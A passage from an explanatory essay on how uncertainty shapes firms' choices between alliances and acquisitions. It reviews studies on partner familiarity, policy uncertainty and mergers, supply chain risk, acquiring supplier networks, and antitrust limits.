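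Folta treats the looser ties as ways to defer an acquisition or in-house development. A firm might take a minority stake, for example, so that it can decide later whether to buy the rest. A researcher who looked only at the first deal would count it as cooperation, even if it led to full control, so these ties are not quite evidence that uncertainty makes firms cooperative.

Beckman, Haunschild and Phillips (2004), in *Friends or strangers?*, studied alliances and shared directors among the 300 largest American firms from 1988 to 1993. Firms facing uncertainty specific to them tended to look for new partners, while those facing market-wide uncertainty strengthened their ties with old ones. Risk pooling could explain this, since a new partner can offset one firm's trouble but not a shock that hits the whole market.

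That explanation may not be needed, because FORRT's atlas lists one replication of the pattern, by Howard and colleagues (2016), and records it as failed. Over a longer period, firms facing uncertainty specific to them tended to reinforce their existing relationships instead.

Other research suggests that familiarity matters more, up to a point, as the stakes become harder to judge. *Friends, Acquaintances, or Strangers?* (Li, Eden and colleagues, 2008) examined 1,159 research alliances. The more radical the innovation a firm was aiming for, the more likely it was to choose a well-known partner over a stranger. But firms preferred strangers to acquaintances.

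Hoetker (2004) suggests that this preference for old partners might end when uncertainty becomes extreme, with firms relying on themselves instead of on partners they trust. As uncertainty increases, past dealings and in-house supply both count for more compared with a supplier's technical ability. When uncertainty is extreme, in-house supply becomes very valuable and past dealings no longer matter.

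### Uncertain politics

Uncertainty about government policy usually leads firms to make fewer acquisitions. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2017) found fewer mergers when taxes, public spending and regulation were harder to predict. The decline was steeper for deals that would be hard to reverse, as real options theory predicts. The decline was smaller for deals that competition prevented a firm from delaying, and for deals that would reduce the firm's risk.

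Nguyen and Phan, in *Policy Uncertainty and Mergers and Acquisitions*, also find that firms make fewer acquisitions and take longer to complete them. Bonaime and colleagues conclude from the terms of the deals that still go ahead that uncertainty strengthens the target's bargaining position, but Nguyen and Phan find that buyers pay lower premiums and benefit partly at the expense of targets that are short of money.

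A merger is usually a poor remedy for political uncertainty, because the buyer is still subject to whatever the government decides. The uncertainty may also make the buyer less sure what the target will be worth, which is a reason for caution, as it was for the policymaker who didn't know how much effect her actions would have.

### Uncertain supplies

When the uncertainty comes from suppliers, buying them is a more direct remedy. In *Supply Chain Risk*, Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang (2023) analysed about 200,000 transcripts of earnings calls held between 2002 and 2020 by some 8,000 companies listed in the United States. They counted phrases typical of a supply chain textbook that appeared near words such as "risk" or "uncertainty".

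Companies whose managers talked more about supply chain risk later added suppliers, especially nearby ones and industry leaders, but didn't drop their suppliers on other continents. They also merged more often with suppliers and customers. The same kind of uncertainty therefore led firms both to diversify and to seek control, although a shortage of money limited how much they could buy.

Ersahin and colleagues also measured whether managers discussed supply chains in positive or negative terms. Using this measure alongside the measure of risk comes close to separating worse average conditions from greater variation. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. Risk predicted the changes in suppliers and the mergers, while negative talk had different effects or none. However, both measures depend on what managers chose to say, and a manager who already planned to buy a supplier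 might have emphasised the risk to justify it.

To deal with that problem, the researchers used the risk that a company's suppliers reported to predict the company's own risk, and the results were similar. This rules out managers' excuse-making as the explanation, but not an upheaval in the industry that affects both a company and its suppliers. An earlier version of the paper (2022) instead used the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the floods in Thailand, after which mergers with suppliers and customers rose. But those disasters destroyed factories as well as making future supplies less certain, so that test can't separate the effects of harshness and unpredictability.

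In the same kind of data, companies tended to invest less when they faced political risk, whereas supply chain risk led them to buy suppliers and customers.

### Buying a firm for its partners

A company can also buy another firm to gain access to that firm's suppliers. Cen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Acquiring Supplier Networks*, using records of individual shipments into the United States from 2007 to 2020. They compared pairs of firms that merged with similar pairs that didn't, and measured how much the two firms in each pair overlapped in the kinds of goods they imported.

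In slides from April 2026, Cen and colleagues report that one standard deviation more overlap raised the probability that a pair of firms would merge by 3.2 percentage points. Mergers are far more common in their matched sample than among firms in general. For listed targets, the result changed little after allowing for product similarity, which could otherwise explain the overlap.

After a merger, the buyer started ordering from the target's suppliers, and was twice as likely to do so if the target had dealt with a supplier for at least three years. Buyers also tended to keep the target's long-serving supply chain staff. These relationships rest on trust that took years to build, so a buyer can't easily create them by placing an order. The target therefore gives up its independence so that the buyer can take over its cooperative relationships.

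The evidence that uncertainty drives such mergers is weaker. Overlap mattered more when supply chain risk was high for targets listed on a stock exchange, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included private targets. Results for trade policy uncertainty were similar. Uncertain policy is generally linked to fewer mergers, but this exception is plausible because a second set of foreign suppliers can protect a firm from a tariff on the first.

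The shipment records end before the tariff changes of 2025, and the evidence from that year is much rougher. ECGI's *M&A and Corporate Governance in an Age of Volatility*, a conference report from a network of corporate governance researchers, describes a weak first quarter amid political turbulence, then a rebound in May. The total value of deals rose, but their number fell to historic lows. This would be consistent with most firms waiting while a few very large ones bought, though interest rates and share prices also affect mergers. In its memo *M&A, Activism and Corporate Governance* (2026), the law firm Cravath reports a large rise in cross-border deals in 2025 and expects tariffs to encourage companies to invest abroad. Neither source separates purchases of suppliers from other mergers.

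### Rivals, customers and the law

Firms can't freely buy or eliminate their rivals. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and it generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. A firm that would like to absorb an unpredictable rival may have to settle for an alliance, and even that may be illegal if the two firms use it to fix prices. The small number of such takeovers is therefore weak evidence that firms don't want them, since the law may be what prevents them. Peace between villages may similarly depend on a government strong enough to stop them from fighting.

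Mergers that the law allows can still harm competitors. Cen and colleagues found signs that a target's rivals lost access to suppliers when the rivals' supply chains overlapped with the buyer's. The targets' sales and value grew.

A merger can also move risk to others instead of removing it. Bloomfield (2024), in *Competition and Risk*, argues that mergers can make the merging firms' trading partners more vulnerable to shocks, and that American courts and agencies generally ignore this when they assess a deal. Suppose two independent factories each supply half the motors that bicycle makers need, and each has a 10% chance of shutting down in a given year. If one buys the other and moves all production to a single site with the same risk, the average supply stays the same, but the chance that bicycle makers get no motors rises from 1% to 10%.
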